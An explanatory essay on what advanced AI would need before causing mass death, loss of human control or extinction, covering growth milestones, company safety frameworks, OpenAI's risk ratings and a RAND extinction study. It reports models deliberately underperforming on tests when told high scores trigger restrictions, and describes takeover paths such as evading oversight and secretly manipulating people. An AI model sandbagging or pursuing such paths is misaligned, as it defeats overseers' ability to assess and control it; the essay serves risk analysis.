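# What advanced AI would need before it could cause a catastrophe: economic, physical and technological thresholds

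## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe futures in which it causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control over the world, or human extinction. Each of these futures requires certain things to exist first, including an AI with particular abilities, power stations, laboratories, robots, money, and in many versions people who do what the AI asks. In this literature, a threshold is the point at which one of these things comes into existence. Writers have proposed many thresholds, from faster growth of the world economy to factories that build more factories, and the question for each is whether a catastrophe could happen before the world reaches it. This question is about what an AI could do, and leaves aside whether it would have any reason to do it.

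What an AI would need before it could cause a catastrophe depends greatly on the catastrophe. If a person uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the model has to give good advice, while the person supplies the motive, the physical work and the laboratory. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces weapons misuse of this kind from a model with the relevant capabilities, through the release of an agent, to mass injury and death. An AI that ruled a world without people would also have to maintain its power supply and replace its own chips. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described in January 2026 what this would require: robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, and eventually mines for high-purity quartz, plants to turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and machines to etch the wafers into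 chips. An AI could be good enough to advise a weapon-maker long before anyone has built this infrastructure.

### Three grades of catastrophe

People who talk about AI "doom" often mean different things. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The same article reports probability estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose estimate was for a "catastrophic outcome". Part of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but some of it may come from different definitions of doom.

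Mass death with survivors is the grade that requires the least of the technology. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause about several million deaths or more, or severely disrupt the global order, and the toll could be far higher. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, pointed out that a disease with a 99.99 percent death rate would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Civilization might well collapse in such a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild as a separate endpoint, because it destroys most of humanity's future. But collapse has similar prerequisites to mass death, since both require a way to do immense damage but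 not a way to find every last person or govern the survivors.

A lasting loss of human control need not kill anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This can happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world's important decisions and resources against human wishes. It can also happen passively, as people and institutions hand over one decision after another. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout. For a takeover, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and stopping others from taking countermeasures. The list does not include factories that run without human workers, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems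 could securely control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

Extinction means the death of every human, and causing it takes more than scaling up a catastrophe that kills many people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors, because populations are scattered and differ in how far they depend on modern infrastructure. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: a goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on once its human supporters were gone. Cotra argues for a requirement similar to the fourth, since an AI that killed the people who kept it running would stop running too. It would first have to become what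 Cotra calls self-sufficient, able to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

The three grades need not occur in order. Control can pass to machines without any deaths, and a terrible epidemic can leave governments in charge. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, points out that an AI could acquire the means of extinction after taking control, so those means need not exist when people lose the power to prevent extinction.

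### What "capability level" can mean

Proposed thresholds often take the form of a capability level, and the phrase can refer to at least four quantities that move separately.

One is what an AI can do in a test. Test scores often overstate how useful a system will be, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mismatch the "evaluation gap". Scores can also understate what a system can do. The same report describes experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would trigger restrictions on their use.

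What an AI can do is different from what people have deployed it to do. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a system's capability from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose and carry out actions without human approval, and from its access, meaning the tools, accounts and people through which it can affect anything. The same model poses a different risk in an isolated test environment than when it can send messages and operate software. The deployment lag, which is the delay between an AI being able to do a task and being widely used for it, may be short or long.

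The physical equipment that the AI commands consists of the robots, power stations, laboratories or weapons that respond to its instructions. This is different from what the world as a whole can produce, whoever controls it. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, is the broadest measure of that capacity.

Electricity gives a simple case in which all four differ. Suppose a model can direct robots through every job in a power station and passes every test that engineers devise. The stations' owners still employ human crews, so the model runs none of them. Factories produce robots in great numbers and could easily make enough to run the grid, but almost all existing robots work in warehouses under other software, so the model controls hardly any. If every human died overnight, the model would have to gain control of robots and put them to work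 before its own power failed. Cotra uses a shorter version of this case to show that an AI with the skills for self-sufficiency might still not be self-sufficient, but adds that the AI might find some creative way out.

Which of the four matters depends on the grade of catastrophe. For an AI that advises a weapon-maker, ability matters most, provided the wrong person can use the model. For active loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. For an AI that means to outlive humanity, equipment is the deciding factor. People disagree about how far apart the four will be in practice. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple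 of years once the raw ability existed. If the lag is longer, a good test score is a much earlier warning sign.

### Necessary conditions and usual forerunners

A necessary condition, or prerequisite, is one without which a given catastrophe could not happen. A sufficient condition guarantees the catastrophe. A usual forerunner tends to come before the catastrophe but is not required for it. An electricity supply that runs without human labour is necessary for today's kind of AI to outlast humanity, but far from sufficient. Widespread commercial use of AI looks more like a usual forerunner of dangerous AI. Companies sell what they can build, so their products would probably appear first.

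In arguments about AI, people easily mistake what will probably come first for what must come first, often starting from a sensible premise. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly weaker AI before anybody builds the extraordinary kind, and the weaker AI will already transform the world. On that view, it is reasonable to forecast that economic growth will speed up before AI is able to take over. But the forecast makes that order only probable, so we could not conclude that a takeover is not yet possible just because growth has not sped up.

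In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded to people who reasoned this way. They held that transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution, had to be at least five years away, because otherwise its massive economic applications would already be visible. Kokotajlo replied in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that faster growth and loss of control are both effects of advancing AI. Each follows the abilities that cause it after some delay, and either delay could be shorter.

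Some invented numbers show how much a forerunner is worth. Say the chance that an AI able to take over already exists is 10 percent. If it exists, there is an 80 percent chance that growth would have sped up by now; if it does not, the chance is 5 percent. Growth has not sped up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such an AI exists falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023,

or a little over 2 percent. The missing forerunner is good news and cuts the estimate by three-quarters. A true prerequisite would have cut it to zero, and with the fate of the species at stake the remaining 2 percent is a lot.

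Claims about what an AI would need also depend on which routes to catastrophe were considered. Vermeer's team looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and found that an AI would need all four of the listed requirements to succeed. Someone who knows of another route can accept the analysis of these three and still reject the conclusion. Requirements that rest on physics, such as a computer's need for power, are harder to avoid than those that rest on a guess about how companies or governments will behave.

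### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long that takes. Christiano also distinguishes them by who is involved, with a fast takeoff looking like a breakthrough within a small group and a slow one like a continuous acceleration.

Writers measure AI takeoff between different start and end points, which causes much confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The researcher Tom Davidson's work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks that people do, and ends at 100 percent. Others measure takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. The same history might be slow by Davidson's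 measure and fast by Bostrom's. AI's effects on the world also need not take off at the same pace as its capabilities.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. A better one might do 5 percent, then 50, and an AI able to do everything people do could do all of it, with millions of copies working at high speed. If AI does half the steps in a project in almost no time and people do the rest at their normal pace, the project takes half as long. At 90 percent it takes a tenth as long, and at 99 percent a hundredth, so most of the acceleration comes when AI does nearly all the steps. This assumes that nothing else slows the work, and Sienicki and Sienicki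 list several things that could, including experiments, hardware production and limited computing budgets. An intelligence explosion also wouldn't add to the world's stock of robots and power stations, at least at first.

### Why the order of events matters

If a threshold must come before a catastrophe, people can watch for it and, until it appears, treat that catastrophe as out of reach. If the catastrophe could happen first, watching for the threshold gives them a false sense of security. A reliable prerequisite would ease what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed.

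Economic growth is an example of a plausible warning signal that can come late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part begins at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year while the rest stands still, it adds about 1.6 percentage points to growth in the fifth year. A statistician could attribute that to a good year. Five years later, the AI part is as large as the rest of the economy. AI progresses steadily throughout, but most of the warning comes in the last three years.

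A real prerequisite can also fail as a warning if people cannot see it or if it is a prerequisite for a catastrophe of a different severity. Kokotajlo advises looking for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which may come years before any visible disaster. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because of its tie to extinction, but expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI has reached it because people still do odd jobs in a largely automated industry. Planned Obsolescence therefore warns against delaying safety measures until a self-sufficient AI clearly exists. An AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret.

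## Economic milestones used to date the arrival of transformative AI

Forecasters need a definition of transformative AI to date its arrival, and several of the best-known definitions are economic. Some are based on the effect AI could have on the economy if people used it wherever it was profitable, while others are based on measured economic growth. Because AI takes time to deploy, the two kinds of definition can give dates years apart for the same AI, yet people often treat them as interchangeable.

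### Comparable to the industrial revolution

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" when it began working on the subject. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term was meant to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. An AI that greatly sped up one important science might be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

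This leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. The second is to be able to perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. The third is for surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI to become the main driver itself.

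The jobs test measures only capability, so an AI could pass it before any employer had bought it. Tying the test to the jobs of 2016 keeps the standard fixed as people move into new kinds of work. The other two routes depend on what happens afterwards, so nobody could be sure that AI had qualified by either one until the transition was well under way. Through the weapons and surveillance route, AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without making anyone richer.

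### Tenfold faster growth

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the historical comparison with a numerical threshold. As Kokotajlo reports it, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Cotra took the factor of ten from the industrial revolution, when growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2 or 3 percent a year, so a tenfold increase would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent.

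Because this definition assumes the AI is used, it is a definition of capability. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Cotra explained that the forecast was about how much computation it would take to train a single model that would create the transition if many copies were at work everywhere. The forecast date is therefore when somebody could train such a model, and faster growth might come later.

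Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, restated Cotra's definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at around 20 to 30 percent a year. Taken literally, this drops Cotra's assumption that the AI is widely adopted and requires the growth to actually happen. If a model could do most jobs but companies took ten years to adopt it, it would be transformative at the start of the decade under Cotra's definition and only towards the end of it under Davidson's.

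Davidson's milestone, "explosive growth", is also an outcome. It means gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30 percent a year. Part of the case for taking it seriously is historical. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A naive extrapolation puts growth at 30 percent within a few decades.

Davidson attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. AI that could replace human workers and researchers might restore the loop, because extra output would pay for extra AI.

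The world economy has never grown at anything like 30 percent a year. Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. But the survey did not mention the long-run acceleration of growth or advanced AI, either of which might have changed some answers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

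### Doubling in four years, doubling in one

Other milestones use doubling times instead of growth rates. Some people date transformative AI to the first year in which world output doubles. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of his essay, Kokotajlo considers this worse than using Cotra's definition. Karnofsky later wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress might push growth to 100 percent a year or more, enough to double output in a year.

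If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The table applies this formula to the milestones.

| Milestone | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the recent rate | 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| Fastest doubling on record | 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 times |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| Cotra's lower figure | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
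| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The record in the second row comes from *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975. Doublings have since slowed to 20 years or more. Even the mildest AI milestone in the table would require growth about four times as fast as that record.

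Paul Christiano's test combines two of these rows to assess how takeoff unfolds rather than when it arrives. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives the exact form, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must be complete by then because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles, unless output fell over the other three years. Without this requirement, almost any takeoff would count as slow. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

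History mostly follows this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many years, and found two apparent cases. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, for which records are sparse, and seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though it would have a loose precedent.

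*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1 unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, and the total was about 1.01 units. The economy therefore nearly doubled over those four years. Even modest growth in human output would have completed that doubling, so this takeoff only just counts as slow under the test.

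If AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The whole economy has grown by about 12 percent over the previous four years, so this takeoff is fast. The test measures how quickly AI's economic output grows, and the dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is about threefold a year if the rest of the economy hardly changes. It is a poor measure of how quickly the AI itself improved, since output could also multiply because companies bought more chips to run the same model.

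The test also counts a doubling of output whatever its cause. If a disaster halved world output and reconstruction restored it within a year, the statistics would show a one-year doubling, so a catastrophe could in principle cause the growth milestone to be reached.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI defines its goal by the work AI can do instead of by economic growth. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures capability, so a system could meet it while people still hold the jobs it can do better. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours worked or wages. It also does not specify whether physical work counts, which greatly affects how much of the economy such a system could run.

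These gaps have caused disagreements, including one that Planned Obsolescence describes from around the start of 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model could not do some useful things that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine, and lagged behind people at learning on the job. Both had access to the same model, and they could not have settled the matter with any growth statistic.

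For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition of AGI in this arrangement changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and OpenAI announced that its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI. New terms in April 2026 made the payments independent of OpenAI's technological progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

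The profit test would have been much easier to meet than any of the growth milestones. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts $42.6 trillion at more than a third of world GDP, so $100 billion is a little under 0.1 percent of world GDP. To grow by 30 percent in a year, the world economy would have to add at least 300 times that $100 billion.

### Why GDP can mislead

All of the growth milestones require statisticians to add up very different goods and services. Coefficient Giving explains that GWP counts each good or service in proportion to its value, so its price determines its weight. This works well enough when prices change slowly, but if machines made nearly everything, the prices of some goods would collapse while others stayed the same.

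A hypothetical economy produces 50 units of manufactured goods and 50 units of personal care, all at $1 each. Over ten years, robots increase the output of goods a thousandfold and their price falls to a tenth of a cent, while the quantity and price of care stay the same. People spend $100 a year at both the start and the end, so the economy has not grown in money terms. At the old prices, output has risen about 500-fold, or 86 percent a year. At the new prices it has only doubled, or 7 percent a year, because all the goods together are now worth no more than the care. The geometric mean of these two multiples, a common compromise, is about 32-fold, or 41 percent a year.

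Measured growth over the same decade can therefore fall well short of explosive growth or far exceed it, depending on which prices statisticians use. Output of drones and machine tools could increase a thousandfold while a reasonable measure of GDP showed a strong but unremarkable boom.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the problem by measuring physical output without converting it into GDP. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that military power, human employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built, regardless of its price. The analysis uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. The entries are in dollars, but Binder considers them detailed enough to closely track physical quantities such as tons and kilowatt-hours.

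Physical output is also hard to add up, because a ton of steel and a kilowatt-hour have no common unit. Binder's main estimate, that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, largely avoids this problem. It uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In von Neumann's solution, every industry grows at the same rate, so when each industry's output doubles, the total doubles too, however the outputs are weighted. The weighting matters again while the automated economy is still being built, because robot production might multiply many times over while electricity supply grows much more slowly.

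A measure of physical production also leaves out most of what people now pay for. Binder points out that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the machine economy can grow. Omitting such services makes the measure better suited to judging whether an AI commands enough equipment to fight a war or outlast humanity, but a poor guide to how well off people are.

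*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses the milestone of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, counting scientific and intellectual advances as technological. This is closer to what many people fear, since new weapons matter more than what they add to GDP. But no statistical office publishes a rate of technological progress, and the paper predicts that progress will speed up unevenly, faster in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

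### Output and ability in late 2026

By late 2026 the world economy had not come close to any of the growth milestones. In August, Binder wrote that physical output was doubling every few decades, which is consistent with growth of around 3 percent a year.

AI companies could grow extremely fast without much effect on world economic growth. If an AI industry with annual revenue of $100 billion doubled that revenue in a year, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to world growth, even if all the added revenue represented new production.

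Measures of ability moved much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had shown the length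 of task doubling every four months, or an eightfold increase each year, and the update found some abilities still improving exponentially.

The trend is more certain than the number of hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide partly because the test contained few very long tasks. METR has since added longer ones, but people's working speeds remain a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

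METR's results don't establish that AI can already do any job that takes a day, because its tasks are largely software tasks and a worker who failed at half of them would need close supervision. Newsroom America also reports much weaker results on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

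*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam compared the companies' figures with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores, this time requiring success on 80 percent of tasks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If this is right, much of the gap between AI's test results and its economic effects exists because AI does worse on real work than on tests, not because people are slow to adopt something that already works.

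Deployment lag probably explains some of the rest. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but that attempts to automate Binder's own job have failed. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from earlier in November, suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A speedup like that inside one company could greatly affect what AI can do next year but would barely change world output.

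Growth in late 2026 is too slow to have met the outcome milestones, which require output to double in four years or grow by 30 percent in one. Slow growth is much weaker evidence about Cotra's original threshold, which depends on how much faster the economy would grow if companies used today's models everywhere it was profitable. The models' failures at judgment and short time horizons in real work suggest that growth would still be well below ten times faster, but neither GDP nor time horizons measure this directly.

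## Mass death and extinction by means that already exist

By late 2026 the world economy was still growing at an ordinary pace, but OpenAI had already concluded that its strongest models could seriously increase the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most of what is needed to cause mass death already exists, including laboratories, warheads, vulnerable computer networks and some people who would misuse them if they could. Killing everyone by the same means is much harder, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

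### How many deaths count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's definition of risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

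Either number is enough, so a cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property without hurting anybody would qualify. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of a hundred separate attacks would not meet the numerical test, even though the deaths would total 4,000.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to something much larger, the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The company chose not to adopt any law's definition and deals with the figures in SB 53 separately. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy does give a benchmark of an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", but gives no number for either.

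These definitions differ enormously in scale. COVID-19 caused about seven million recorded deaths, some 140,000 times California's figure. Extinction would cause more than a thousand times as many deaths as were recorded in the pandemic. A low figure makes sense in a law, since regulators want to learn of a danger well before it threatens millions, but it also means a model can pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense without endangering civilization.

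### Capability levels for weapons

The three companies also describe which capabilities would make them consider a model dangerous without extra safeguards. Anthropic has two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

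OpenAI and Google draw their lines in similar places, though in different terms.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training produce known kinds of weapon | Replaces scarce specialists in developing novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023, for the higher level |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process using connected equipment | Tools available in 2021, for the lower level |
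| Google | Creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm by people with low to medium resources | Adds to the expected harm from such people at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The last column matters because if a company compared each new model only with the one before, every model might add only a little danger even as the total grew very large. A fixed point of comparison prevents this. Google partly relaxes this comparison when deciding whether to release a model, by considering what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk.

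Google's phrase "expected harm" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people, and a new model raises the chance to 2 in 1,000. The model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years there is no attack. A model could therefore pass a threshold based on expected harm years before a disaster, or without one ever happening.

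Neither these levels for biological and chemical weapons nor the companies' levels for cyberattacks mention economic growth. They do not mention robots either, because the person misusing the model can do the physical work. OpenAI's highest biological tier comes closest to mentioning them, since a model can reach it by operating laboratory equipment through the full process without human intervention. That would take a well-equipped laboratory, but not an automated economy. Anthropic's separate threshold for automated research concerns the pace of research rather than the number of robots, though it names robotics and energy among the fields in which fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

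For nuclear weapons, physical materials and equipment are a much bigger obstacle, and a model's knowledge of bomb design would not supply them. OpenAI points out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment as well as expertise, much of it classified. The company therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and prioritizes testing biological capabilities because the potential harm is greater.

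Computer systems are easier for a model to reach. A model meets OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Whether anyone would die depends on the target. An attack on a hospital or power grid is more likely to kill people than one on a bank, which could exceed California's $1 billion figure without a single death. Google expects defenders to adapt to cyberattacks, partly by using AI themselves, but considers defences against some biological and chemical threats difficult to build.

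Google describes its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. If a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable, which is reasonable as long as Google has foreseen the paths that matter.

### What OpenAI's ratings show

OpenAI has published ratings of its models' capabilities under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating means that a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" rating means that it could introduce unprecedented new ones.

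In June 2025, OpenAI's models were approaching a High rating in biology. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

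OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that this was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, lists separate tests for High biological capabilities, which make a known route to severe harm easier, and Critical ones, which open a new route.

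These ratings are less precise than they look. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence of the capability, because it cannot rule the capability out. It also acknowledges that some of its tests can show only that a model falls short of a threshold. The ratings can also be too low, because better tools and techniques can get more out of a model after its release, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound.

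The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gives some support to the biological rating. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, and found it highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models instead of a clear jump in ability. It also found that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the separate filtering systems were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and the versions with full public safeguards had refused them throughout. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards or obtain a version without them, and would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

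Even so, the ratings are strong evidence that explosive economic growth need not come first. OpenAI rated a model Critical for cyberattacks in a year when world output was growing by around 3 percent. If the rating is right, an AI can gain this ability without explosive growth. An attack using such a model would not need faster growth either, because it would rely on existing laboratories and computer networks.

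### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In a RAND study published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could go beyond mass death and kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global disaster or the collapse of society as extinction.

As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, the team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would disprove this, so the researchers put aside their scepticism and tried to construct one. They worked through how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to the species.

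The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction, even if an AI could somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The explosions could not directly reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. The team found that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most fuel to burn.

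The meteor comparison is suggestive but inconclusive, because it doesn't show how much ash people could survive. The team also concluded only that some people would probably live. In the full study, it judged two ways AI could lead to nuclear war to be serious risks: deceiving people with the authority to use the weapons, and gaining unauthorized control of nuclear systems. Either could kill an enormous number of people.

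Disease came closer to extinction. Vermeer's example, in which a pathogen with a 99.99 percent death rate leaves more than 800,000 people alive, assumes that it reaches everyone. More generally, if a disease reaches a share *r* of a population *N* and kills a share *d* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *r* × *d*).

A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million people alive out of a population of 8.2 billion, ten times as many as in Vermeer's example. A disease would have to kill more than 99.99996 percent of humanity to leave fewer than 3,000 people, roughly the number Vermeer thought could revive the species.

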